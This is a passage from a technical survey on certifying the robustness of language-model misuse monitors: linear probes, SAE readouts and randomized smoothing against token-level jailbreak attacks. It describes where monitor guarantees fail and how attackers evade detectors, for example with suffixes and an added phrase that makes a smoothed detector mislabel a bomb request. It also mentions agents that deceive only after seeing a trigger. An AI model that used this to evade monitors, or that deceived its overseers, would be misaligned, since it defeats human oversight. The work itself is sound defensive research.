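The boxes also leave out many harmful activations. When Kezins and colleagues built a box for Llama from 9,900 examples, it contained only 23% of the activations of 100 new harmful examples. Clustering raised this to 28% at best. They attribute the low figure to the wide spread of the larger model's representations of harm, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. In any one direction, a new example from the same distribution has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the first 9,900. If Llama's 4,096 directions were independent, the new example would fall inside the box only about 44% of the time. The same calculation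 gives 86% for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured for GPT-2.

They also fitted Gaussian mixtures to the activations, which give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. If h is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is also Gaussian, with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so the share of the distribution above the threshold is easy to compute. For a mixture, this share is the weighted average over the components. The coverage figures in the table come from this calculation. At the lower threshold, coverage rose to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2. For Llama the two thresholds were the same, so coverage stayed at 80%.

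These percentages depend on how well the mixture fits, and they match measured recall poorly for BERT and Llama. BERT's mixture has a single component, so its coverage is calculated only from the mean and spread of the examples' scores, assuming they follow a bell curve. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples score above the threshold would be simpler and wouldn't need that assumption. BERT misses at least one harmful example despite its 100% coverage, because that example scored 0.070, below the lower threshold of 0.13.

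The exact formula for the worst corner is still useful, but it needs a better region, such as a box that contains only the activations reachable by changing one prompt. That box could be much smaller, and a failure inside it would be more informative.

### Building stability into the readout

To certify a classifier that reads many SAE features, a developer needs a bound on how much the whole feature vector can change. A Lipschitz constant L provides one, because moving h by δ changes the feature vector by at most L‖δ‖. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses such a constant to prove that the SAE's reconstruction error grows by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖. However, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in h can make a feature jump from zero to a clearly positive value.

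Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose an SAE with a more stable target. For each activation vector h, the ideal feature vector z has no negative entries and minimizes

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ uᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂‖z‖².

D contains the directions that the SAE adds up to reconstruct h. The λ₁ term keeps most features at zero, with a separate weight uᵢ for each feature, and the λ₂ term penalizes large values. Two features with similar directions can reconstruct h almost equally well, so without the λ₂ term, a slight change in h may shift the activation from one to the other. The λ₂ term, also used in a statistical method called the elastic net, makes the best solution unique and limits how fast it can change as h changes.

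The proof compares the solutions for two activation vectors. If the vectors differ by Δh and the solutions by Δz, the conditions for a minimum imply

‖DΔz‖² + 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖·‖DΔz‖.

Moving the first term to the right leaves an expression that is at most ‖Δh‖²/4, whatever the value of ‖DΔz‖. It follows that

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖Δh‖ / (2√(2λ₂)).

The theorem holds for a fixed dictionary and fixed weights uᵢ, but it covers the ideal solution, not the encoder that a monitor would run. That encoder is a single ReLU layer trained to approximate the solution. Its own Lipschitz constant is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which a developer can compute for any ReLU SAE, with or without the elastic-net penalty.

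The theorem's constant is also large in practice. Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 10⁻⁴, which gives a constant of about 35, and scale all activations to length 1. Moving h by a tenth of its length could then change the ideal features by up to 3.5. Lowering the constant to 1 would require a λ₂ of 0.125, which is 1,250 times larger, and Chaudhry and colleagues warn that too large a value makes the features dense and hard to interpret. Even at 10⁻⁴, with roughly 32 active features on Llama-3.1-8B, their SAE accounted for 20% of the variance in the activations, compared with 51% for a TopK SAE. However, it left fewer features permanently unused, 55% instead of 88%.

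An alarm that depends on a single ReLU feature can be certified without a Lipschitz constant for the whole SAE. A feature with a score of 0.3 and a direction of length 1 has an exact radius of 0.3. Dividing the same score by a whole-SAE constant of 35 would give a radius of less than 0.01.

Training can also encourage a probe to be stable without proving that it is. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (Luan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains small networks to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. During training, the method changes the input or adds noise to the activations, and penalizes the probe if its confidence rises as the change or noise grows. This penalty is modeled on Lyapunov functions, which are quantities whose steady decrease proves that a dynamical system settles down.

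The result was tested on four language models. As the size of the change rose from 0 to 1, average confidence fell smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.69 to 0.48 for Llama-3-8B. The experiment gives no certified radius, because individual scores can rise while the average falls, and a training penalty doesn't guarantee anything about new inputs. The probe also receives the size of the change as an input, so it could satisfy the penalty by lowering its confidence whenever that number rises, regardless of the activations.

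More fundamentally, an alarm needs a different kind of stability. Luan and colleagues want confidence to fall as the input moves away from the original, whereas a misuse monitor's score should stay high. On a set of trivia questions with Llama-3-8B, their training raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 78.8% for an ordinary probe to 86.5%. But better accuracy on natural inputs doesn't show that a probe can withstand an attacker.

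### How far a changed token moves the activation

To apply a readout certificate to text, a developer has to know how far changing a token can move h. The example monitor has a certified radius of 4, so if h has length 100, the certificate covers movements of up to 4% of that length. Published measurements suggest that changes to the text often move activations much farther, though most of these measurements don't isolate the effect of a single token change on a middle layer.

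The smallest changes in activations come from rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models with different batch sizes and number formats, which slightly alter the arithmetic. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1% of their length. Across all settings, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed. The probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so margins may be smaller on harder safety tasks.

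This doesn't mean that these probes have a certified radius of 1%. Moving the example's h by 1 in a random direction would typically change its score by about 0.016, while moving it by 1 in the worst direction would change the score by 1. Rounding errors aren't completely random, and Khatri found that they tend to be largest where the activations vary most. But unlike an attacker's perturbations, they aren't chosen to change the probe's score.

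Different text moves activations far more. When two runs were processing different tokens at the same position, the distance between their vectors after the third layer was about as large as the vectors themselves. When the generated text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts from final-layer probes differed at the 20th generated token. The rest stayed the same, even though the differences in activations are probably well outside any radius that a developer could certify.

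A monitor that reads the last token must also be robust to changes earlier in the text. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared the vectors of the same word in different contexts. In three models, the distance was greatest in the middle layers, where typical cosine distances ranged from about 0.19 to 0.63. For vectors of equal length, this is a shift of 60% to 110% of that length. The whole context changed in these comparisons, so replacing one token might move the vector much less.

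*Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) replaced two words in a sentence about enjoying a day at the park. At layer 8, the vectors of three unchanged words moved by 4.2 to 7.1, and the vector of the start marker moved by 2.2. The result comes from a single pair of sentences, and a distance of 4 in that model can be compared to a radius of 4 in the example only if the vectors have similar lengths.

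In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced one token at a time in 500 film reviews with its nearest neighbour in the embedding table and followed the effect through a 12-layer BERT model. The average displacement grew with each layer except the last, where it fell. It grew even though they kept only the five positions in each review where the replacement affected the embeddings least, and an attacker would choose much more disruptive replacements.

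The length of a displacement doesn't determine whether the alarm stays on. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, prove that two displacements of the same length can have opposite effects on a linear readout. They also rewrote multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B and studied how the vector of the last prompt token moved. Changing the direction of that movement while keeping its size could change the model's answer. For a probe, it would therefore be useful to measure the change in score, w·δ, as well as ‖δ‖. If a token moves h by 50 almost at right angles to w, the alarm stays on, even though the radius of 4 doesn't guarantee it.

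*PSF-Med* (2026) gives an example of a large movement along a direction that matters. It compared questions to MedGemma 4B, a medical model that reads images and text, with paraphrases that changed the model's answer. In one case, an SAE feature at layer 17 went from essentially inactive to 268. If the feature's direction has length 1, h must have moved by at least about 268. This case is extreme and was chosen because the answer changed, but it shows that a paraphrase can turn a feature fully on or off.

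None of these studies reports both the margin of a misuse probe and the largest displacement that one token can cause. A developer could measure both directly for a single short prompt. The example prompt has about a million one-token replacements, so testing them all means running about 20 million tokens through the first 20 layers. If the lowest score is at least 2, the developer has proved a radius of one token without a bound on ‖δ‖. Replacing two tokens produces too many prompts to run.

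## Smoothing the monitor over random token changes

Randomized smoothing avoids having to run every changed prompt by replacing the original monitor with a smoothed one. The developer makes many copies of the prompt, alters random tokens in each and runs the original, or base, monitor on every copy. The smoothed monitor raises an alarm if the base monitor does so on a large enough share of the copies. An attacker who replaces two tokens has no influence on the copies in which the random changes hide both, which limits how far the attacker can lower that share. The proof needs only the number of alarms, so it works for a network of any size.

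### The procedure

1. Choose the type of noise and the noise rate β. Masking replaces each token with a blank symbol with probability β, independently of the others. Random replacement puts in a different token, drawn at random from the vocabulary.
2. Run the base monitor on N altered copies and count the alarms.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence limit on the clean alarm rate p_A, the probability that an altered copy of the original prompt raises an alarm. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is designed for yes-or-no counts. If all of a million copies raise an alarm, the 99% limit is 0.01^(1/1,000,000), or 0.9999954.
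4. For d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute p_adv, the lowest alarm rate possible for a prompt that differs from the original in d tokens.
5. Compare p_adv with the alarm share threshold τ. The certified radius is the largest d for which p_adv is at least τ.

With β = 0.1, the noise alters two of the example prompt's 20 tokens on average and leaves about 12% of the copies unchanged.

### The worst case as a knapsack problem

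The proof uses only one fact about the base monitor, its clean alarm rate p_A, so step 4 has to cover every monitor with that rate. The worst case is the set of alarm-raising altered texts that gives the original prompt x an alarm rate of p_A and the attacker's prompt x′ the lowest possible rate. Let p(z|x) be the probability that the noise turns x into the text z. Each text z that raises an alarm adds p(z|x) to the alarm rate of x and p(z|x′) to the alarm rate of x′.

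Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem. Each text z is an item that takes up p(z|x) of the space and adds p(z|x′) to a total, and the opponent has to fill a knapsack of size p_A while keeping that total as low as possible. The opponent does best by taking items in order of the likelihood ratio p(z|x′)/p(z|x), lowest first, until the knapsack is full. The resulting total is p_adv. No method that uses only p_A can prove a higher value, because the opponent's choices describe a possible monitor. A tighter bound would need some other fact about the base monitor, such as how quickly its score can change.

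For masking, some altered copies of x still have the original token in at least one of the d changed positions. Noise can't turn x′ into such a text, so the ratio is 0. In the other copies, the noise has masked all d positions. These texts are equally likely to come from x and x′, so the ratio is 1, and their total probability is β^d.

The opponent first places alarms on the free texts, which have a total probability of 1 − β^d. Any alarms left over must go on the texts that the two prompts share, where they count fully. The result is

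p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

Suppose that 995,000 of a million masked copies of the example prompt raise an alarm, with β = 0.1. The 99% lower confidence limit on p_A is about 0.9948. For two changed tokens, p_adv is at least 0.9948 − 0.99 = 0.0048. For three, the lower bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee. The certified radius is therefore two if τ is at most 0.0048.

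### Random replacement

With random replacement, a changed position may by chance show the attacker's token in a copy of the original prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of any particular replacement is α = β/(V − 1). For one changed token, there are three groups of copies:

| Token at the changed position | Probability from the original prompt | Probability from the attacker's prompt |
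|---|---|---|
| Original token | 1 − β | α |
| Some third token | β − α | β − α |
| Attacker's token | α | 1 − β |

The opponent fills the knapsack from the top row down. If p_A lies between 1 − β and 1 − α, this gives

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β) + α,

which is better than the masking bound by only α. With β = 0.1 and V = 50,000, α is 0.000002. For d changed tokens, the developer groups the copies by i, the number of changed positions that differ from the original prompt, and j, the number that differ from the attacker's prompt. Each group has the likelihood ratio (α/(1 − β))^(j−i) and the total probability

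C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V − 2)^(i+j−d) · αⁱ · (1 − β)^(d−i)

under the original prompt. There are few groups, so a computer can sort them and fill the knapsack almost instantly.

As the vocabulary grows, α goes to zero and the attacker's token almost never appears by chance. The opponent then learns as little from a third token as from a blank, and the two bounds converge. For the same p_A, random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking if β is at most 1 − 1/V. Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that a masked copy can be turned into a randomly replaced one without knowing the original prompt. The replaced copy therefore can't contain more evidence than the masked copy about which prompt it came from.

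The two methods differ when p_A is exactly 1. Random replacement can turn any prompt into any other text of the same length, so an alarm rate of 1 means that every such text raises an alarm, and the radius is unlimited. No finite sample can establish this, and such a monitor would be useless. In practice, p_A is often lower with random replacement than with blanks, because the base monitor can detect blanks directly but must infer which words are random.

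### The ceiling on the certified radius

The masking bound is at least τ when β^d ≥ 1 − p_A + τ. Since p_A can't exceed 1, d changed tokens can be certified only if

β^d ≥ τ.

This ceiling applies even to a base monitor that never misses an altered copy. The next table gives the certified radius for masking at τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the value Chen and colleagues use.

| Clean alarm rate p_A | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
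|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.9999 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 (the ceiling) | 4 | 7 | 14 |

If the smoothed monitor took a majority vote, τ would be 0.5, and β = 0.1 would be too small to certify even one token. Certifying two tokens would require a β of at least 0.71, which would leave fewer than six of the example's 20 tokens visible on average. Smoothing works much better for images, where Gaussian noise can give large radii at τ = 0.5 even when p_A is only 0.6. This is because noisy versions of two similar images overlap heavily, while masked copies of two different texts are the same only when the masking hides every difference.

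A higher noise rate β raises the ceiling on the certified radius, but it also hides more of the prompt, which lowers p_A. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, Chen and colleagues found that raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the ceiling from 4 to 14 tokens but reduced the average certified radius from 1.82 to 0.94 tokens.

### What a low threshold demands

With τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the smoothed monitor raises an alarm if the base monitor flags 46 altered copies of a prompt in a million. It therefore avoids a false alarm on a harmless prompt only if the base monitor flags almost none of the altered copies.

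Keeping the number of flagged copies under the limit is harder than not flagging the prompt itself. For the question "How do I stop someone from building a bomb?" with β = 0.1, the noise masks "stop", "someone" and "from" and leaves the other six words visible in about 530 copies per million. The remaining words look like a request for instructions. If the base monitor flags those copies, the smoothed monitor raises a false alarm, because 530 per million is more than ten times the limit.

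Chen and colleagues chose this τ using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions. They ran the detector on 100,000 altered copies of each prompt. If the detector flags none of the copies, the 99% upper limit on the prompt's alarm rate is 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. They caution that they used the same prompts to choose the threshold, so the result isn't an independent estimate of the false alarm rate on other harmless text. Their detectors also had instructions to answer "Safe" whenever a request was unclear.

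A linear probe can't follow such instructions, so the developer would have to raise its score threshold t. At such a low τ, the smoothed monitor behaves almost as if it took the highest score over thousands of altered copies, and a harmless prompt that normally scores a little below t will often score above it in a few of them. Raising t prevents this but lowers p_A for harmful prompts, which quickly shrinks the radius, as the table shows. The deployed monitor must also run enough copies to detect such a small share of alarms. If the true share is 46 in a million, 1,000 copies will produce no alarm about 95% of the time.

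### Results for text detectors

Chen and colleagues certified detectors that read text, not activations. Each was a language model with a prompt telling it to label the user's request "Safe" or "Unsafe". They used the 50 AdvBench requests for which they estimated the Human Bound, with a million altered copies per request and a 99% confidence limit for each. Before the detector saw a copy, another model tried to restore the damaged text. This was a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct text from corrupted versions. The average certified radii with β = 0.1 were:

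| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These radii depend on the threshold τ being tiny. Across three of the detectors, the average radius with masking fell from 1.64 to 1.15 when τ rose to 0.001, to 0.89 at 0.01, and to zero at 0.1. At τ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, certifying even one token would require a p_A of exactly 1.

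The model that restores the text matters just as much. When Chen and colleagues used Vicuna or Llama-3, the radius was zero because these models often repeated their instructions or produced irrelevant text. With GPT-4o, the radius for masking rose to 2.76, above the estimated Human Bound of 2.12. This suggests that GPT-4o sometimes fills in harmful words from context after the noise or the attacker has removed them. Restoration can also replace harmful words with harmless ones. In one case, "hack into" a corporate network became "log into" it.

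For suffix attacks, Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed, added 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after the tenth token. The average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.41 with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. The radius counts replaced tokens within the noisy region, so it doesn't mean that the alarm survives any six-token suffix.

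The larger radius comes mostly from the assumption that the attacker can't change the first ten tokens. AdvBench requests are short, so ten visible tokens usually reveal the harmful purpose, and p_A is close to 1. The measured radii for masking are close to the maximum: 3.87 out of 4 at β = 0.1, 6.57 out of 7 at 0.25 and 12.35 out of 14 at 0.5. At β = 1 the radius is infinite because every token after the tenth is masked. The detector would also miss any harmful request that came after ten harmless tokens.

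Smoothing looks much better when tested against attacks. Chen and colleagues built a strong attack that has full access to the model and its defence and searches for a 20-token suffix. Under this attack, models with non-random defences refused only 0–2% of the time, while models defended by masking or random replacement refused 80–88% of the time. But when they added "do not answer this question" to a request about bombs, the detector smoothed by masking labelled it safe. The automated search had difficulty with the randomness, so its failures are weak evidence that no successful suffix exists.

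### Why longer prompts don't help as much as they should

Smoothing also limits how high p_A can be. Suppose that a request becomes harmless once all K of its key tokens are gone. The noise hits all K with probability β^K, and a correct detector raises no alarm on those copies, so

p_A ≤ 1 − β^K.

Chen and colleagues use the term Bayesian Bound for the radius that follows from this highest possible p_A. With masking, certifying d tokens requires β^d ≥ β^K + τ. The radius is thus at most K − 1, as in the Human Bound, and τ can lower it further.

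When Chen and colleagues repeated each request to make longer prompts, the certified radius didn't keep up with the rising Human Bound:

| Times the request appears | Human Bound | Bayesian Bound, β = 0.25 | Certified, masking, β = 0.25 | Certified, masking, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.90 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.84 | 3.88 |

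(They computed the Bayesian Bound for random replacement, so it can slightly exceed the masking ceiling of 7.)

The gap between the two bounds seems to widen because the certified radii level off just below 4 and 7, the ceilings set by τ. Chen and colleagues instead attribute it to noise that removes more of the needed information as prompts get longer. But a request with three key tokens has 15 of them after five repetitions, and the chance that the noise hits all 15 is about one in a billion at β = 0.25, so losing information is hardly a problem for such prompts. A higher noise rate would raise the ceiling, and very repetitive prompts could probably tolerate it. Natural long prompts may tolerate it less well, since they might mention the harmful purpose only once.

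### What other smoothing defences assume

Some defences report much larger radii, or high guaranteed success rates, but rely on assumptions that an attacker could violate. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B. Its method, certified semantic smoothing, makes altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over them. In each copy, the model can attend to only a random 70% of the user's tokens, plus the whole chat template, which is the fixed text that the application adds around the user's message. The method also fine-tunes the model to recognize harmful requests from partial prompts.

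The reported radius can't be right, because a single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, and if all of those copies switch their vote, the majority is lost. The published proof also rules it out. It requires the gap between the two vote shares to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of copies in which every changed token is hidden. For one changed token this is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, but the gap can't be larger than 1. The theorem states a weaker condition, that the gap exceeds 1 − 2ρ, but this doesn't follow from the proof. Even that condition would allow a radius of at most 7 with the 100,000 copies that Cheng and colleagues used. They also report that one jailbreak method's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, a result that doesn't depend on the theorem.

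CluCERT, by Wang and colleagues, replaces random words with synonyms and discards altered copies whose meaning seems to have drifted. With ChatGPT-3.5, the average radii ranged from 1.16 words on mathematics problems to 3.51 on news classification. These certificates depend on several things that the proof doesn't establish:

- A language model first shortens the text to its most important words, and the certificate covers only the shortened version. An attacker who changes the full text might change which words survive.
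- The proof assumes that a replaced word leaves no trace in the altered copy. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the attacker's word can still influence the copy.
- The formula includes a worst-case factor for how often the changed words affect the prediction. Wang and colleagues replace it with an estimate that assumes the prediction is roughly independent of which words the noise leaves in place. An attacker would choose words for which this is false.

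SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, changes random characters in copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. Its guarantee assumes that an attack suffix stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. The attacks' success rate falls exponentially as more characters change, but it doesn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%.

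They therefore assume only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. In their example, k = 6 and ε = 0.05, and about ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. But k and ε come from tests of known attacks, and the attacker isn't allowed to adapt to the defence. Someone who found a suffix that still worked after more changes would invalidate both numbers. Chen and colleagues used similar character noise to certify detectors without any such assumption. When the attacker could change characters anywhere in the prompt, their best average certified radius was 3.84 characters.

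Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, damage each copy and then repair it, for instance by checking the spelling or paraphrasing. They prove that a majority vote over N copies leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy does so with a probability of at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ε = 0.05, this is 0.89 with ten copies and 0.54 with a thousand. The theorem limits the sampling error, but the attacker chooses the prompt and can lower the refusal probability itself. Lin and colleagues assume that this probability rises at least in proportion to the amount of noise. They call the rate a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change and doesn't guarantee that it rises.

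Erase-and-check, the method of Kumar and colleagues described earlier, assumes only that the filter flags the original harmful prompt. It uses no random sampling, so its guarantee has no sampling error. It raises more false alarms, however, because one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that it resembles smoothing with an extremely small τ.

Apart from *CERT-ED* and other work on edit distance, most of these guarantees cover only substitutions or suffixes. According to *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), existing certified defences against jailbreaks are also limited to a single turn. Their perturbation sets don't include attacks that start with harmless questions and escalate over several messages.

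### Smoothing a probe

The developer would smooth the example monitor by running each altered copy through the first 20 layers, applying the probe and counting the alarms. The proof is the same as for a text detector, but the probe has to work on altered text. At β = 0.1, certifying a radius of two tokens requires an alarm on just over 99% of the copies.

Most language models that generate text were not trained with a mask symbol. Cheng and colleagues avoid introducing one by blocking attention to the hidden tokens. However, a hidden token still has its own activation vector, even if no other token can attend to it. A probe that averages over all positions would read that vector, and the proof would fail, so the probe must skip hidden positions. A probe that normally reads the last token of the prompt should instead read a token from the chat template, because template tokens are never hidden.

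Fine-tuning the model on partial prompts could raise p_A, but it would change the model that the developer wants to monitor. Retraining only the probe on activations from altered copies of prompts takes less compute and leaves the model unchanged. It is an open question whether a linear probe trained this way can reach 99%.

A more basic objection is that a smoothed probe mostly reads activations from altered copies of the prompt, rather than those the model computes when it answers the original. For the 20-token prompt, 12% of the copies are unchanged and reproduce the original activations. For a 200-token conversation, the share is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, so a million copies would almost certainly all be altered. If another model restores the text first, the probe reads activations from a text that the user never wrote.

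How much this matters depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. Whether a user is asking for malware is mostly a property of the text, so a smoothed probe can detect it by acting as a text classifier built on the model's first 20 layers. The developer still doesn't need a separate detector model, but loses the main reason for using a probe, which was that it took little compute.

The noise may also remove a probe's advantage over simple text classifiers. Suppose a user writes a harmful request in a cipher that the model can read but a simple text classifier can't. An ordinary probe might detect the harmful meaning once the model has decoded it. If the noise changes a tenth of the characters or tokens, the model may fail to decode the request, and the certified radius would then be zero.

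The objection is stronger for probes that look for deception or a hidden goal in an AI agent. The agent might start to deceive only after it notices a particular detail in an email, and many altered copies of the transcript would lack that detail. Even if the probe flags nearly all the copies, the certificate is about how the model processes similar transcripts, but the developer wanted to know what the model was computing when it chose its action.

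A partial remedy is to keep the ordinary probe and raise an alarm if either it or the smoothed monitor does. The certificate remains valid because the probe can't suppress the smoothed monitor's alarms. The probe still reads the real computation, though without a guarantee, and the combined system raises the false alarms of both.

A probe may not need smoothing against suffix attacks. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so adding text at the end leaves the original prompt's activations unchanged, apart from rounding. If the monitor scores each token separately and takes the maximum, like some of the probes described earlier, a suffix can't lower that maximum, so a harmful prompt that raises an alarm by itself will still raise one with any suffix, however long. This is in effect erase-and-check in a single run, and the probe uses activations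 from the same run that produces the answer.

The argument is a complete proof from the input text to the alarm, but only for this perturbation set. It fails if the probe averages over the prompt or reads only the final token. It also requires that the added text not change how the end of the prompt is tokenized, unless the highest score comes from an earlier word. The proof doesn't cover changes before the highest-scoring token, because they can alter that token's activations.

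## Smoothing activations and explanations

Randomized smoothing can also certify the value of a feature, a set of active features or the parts of a model that make up a circuit. Researchers developed most of these proofs for images, where the noise is continuous. The developer adds a small random number to every entry of a vector instead of masking tokens.

### The Gaussian certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. The developer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry, runs the base monitor on many noisy copies and takes a majority vote. If the clean alarm rate p_A is above one half, the vote stays the same as long as the vector moves by less than

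R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. With p_A = 0.9, R falls to 0.64. If the threshold τ on the share of alarms is not one half, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

As with token noise, the proof considers the worst case over all monitors with the same p_A. When the vector moves by δ, the alarm rate falls most for a linear monitor whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. That monitor's alarm rate after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches R.

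The number of copies sampled limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies raise an alarm, the 99% lower limit on p_A is 0.9995 and R is 3.3σ. Using ten times as many copies raises R only to 3.9σ, so a much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of images as correct at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy was 44%, and they certified 12% at a radius of 3.

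### Where to add the noise

The certificate covers only changes to the vector that receives the noise. If the developer adds noise to h at layer 20, the certificate covers changes to h at that layer, such as rounding errors. An attacker changes the text, which may move h farther than R before the developer adds the noise.

For a linear probe, adding noise at layer 20 doesn't improve the readout certificate. In the example monitor, the noise gives the score a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation σ. The alarm rate is therefore Φ(4/σ), and R is σ × 4/σ = 4, exactly what the margin gave without noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear classifier. Estimating the alarm rate by sampling can make the certified radius smaller, since 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 1 certify at most 3.3. Noise at this layer is more useful for readouts whose scores can jump,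 such as a TopK SAE.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) explains how to extend such a proof back to the input. The developer needs a bound Δ on how much the layers before the noise can magnify a change. A radius R at layer 20 then covers input changes up to R/Δ. But the bounds for successive layers multiply, so the combined bound gets looser with each layer, and the paper therefore recommends adding noise early.

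It also warns against connections that bypass the noise. In a transformer, adding noise at layer 10 to only the last token's vector would leave such a bypass, because later layers can read the other tokens' clean vectors through attention. A probe that reads several layers would also bypass the noise if one of those layers came before it.

Adding noise to the embeddings covers the whole network, but it makes the text hard to read. Suppose all token embeddings are a distance of 1 apart. Replacing two tokens then moves the full input by √2. With p_A = 0.99 and a majority vote, certifying this change requires σ = 0.61. At that noise level, about a fifth of the vocabulary, or 10,000 tokens, would typically be closer to a noisy embedding than the original token is. Even with the tiny τ of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ that Chen and colleagues used for token noise, σ would have to be 0.23, and about 700 tokens would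 be closer.

A large photograph can tolerate such noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. A prompt has less repetition. Masking therefore seems better against arbitrary token replacements, because it leaves the other tokens readable.

### Certifying a value

Some monitors pass on a number, such as the strength of a feature, instead of an alarm. One way to certify a number is to average it over the noisy copies. If the output always lies between l and u and its average is m, then after a movement of δ the average is at least

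l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((m − l)/(u − l)) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection as Regression* that this bound is loose when the possible range is wide. In the worst case, a few copies with the extreme value u account for the whole average, and a small movement removes most of them. An SAE feature's activation has no natural upper limit, so a developer would also have to set one.

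Chiang and colleagues use the median instead. For any value s, whether the output exceeds s is a yes-or-no question, so the Gaussian certificate applies. The median after a movement of δ is therefore at least the original value at the percentile Φ(−‖δ‖/σ). For a movement of 0.5σ, this is the 31st percentile. The proof needs no upper limit on the output, and the bound is tight if the values on the noisy copies are close together.

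As an example, suppose that a developer caps a feature's activation at 100 and that its values on the noisy copies follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Ignoring sampling error, the two methods give these lower bounds:

| Movement | Bound on the average | Bound on the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| σ | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 2σ | 0.01 | 3.0 |

A developer who prefers the average can improve the bound on it by using the full distribution of values. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) bound the share of copies above each of several levels and combine the results. Their example is a classifier that scores exactly 0.55 on every copy. A developer who knows only the average has to allow for a classifier that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, so the average is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 only for movements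 up to 0.13σ. With 10,000 copies that all score 0.55, a bound on the share at that level extends the guarantee to about 2σ.

A similar method covers a whole activation vector. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the cosine similarity between the original feature vector of an image and the averaged vector of a changed image. This similarity is a single number between −1 and 1, so the bound on an average applies. If S is the average of (1 + cosine)/2 over noisy copies of the original, the similarity is at least 0.5 for every movement up to

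σ(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)).

They tested three image encoders, which turn images into vectors for multimodal models, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. For CLIP with σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.101. Adding two small networks, one to remove noise from the image and one to correct the resulting vector, raised the average radius to 0.455 without retraining CLIP.

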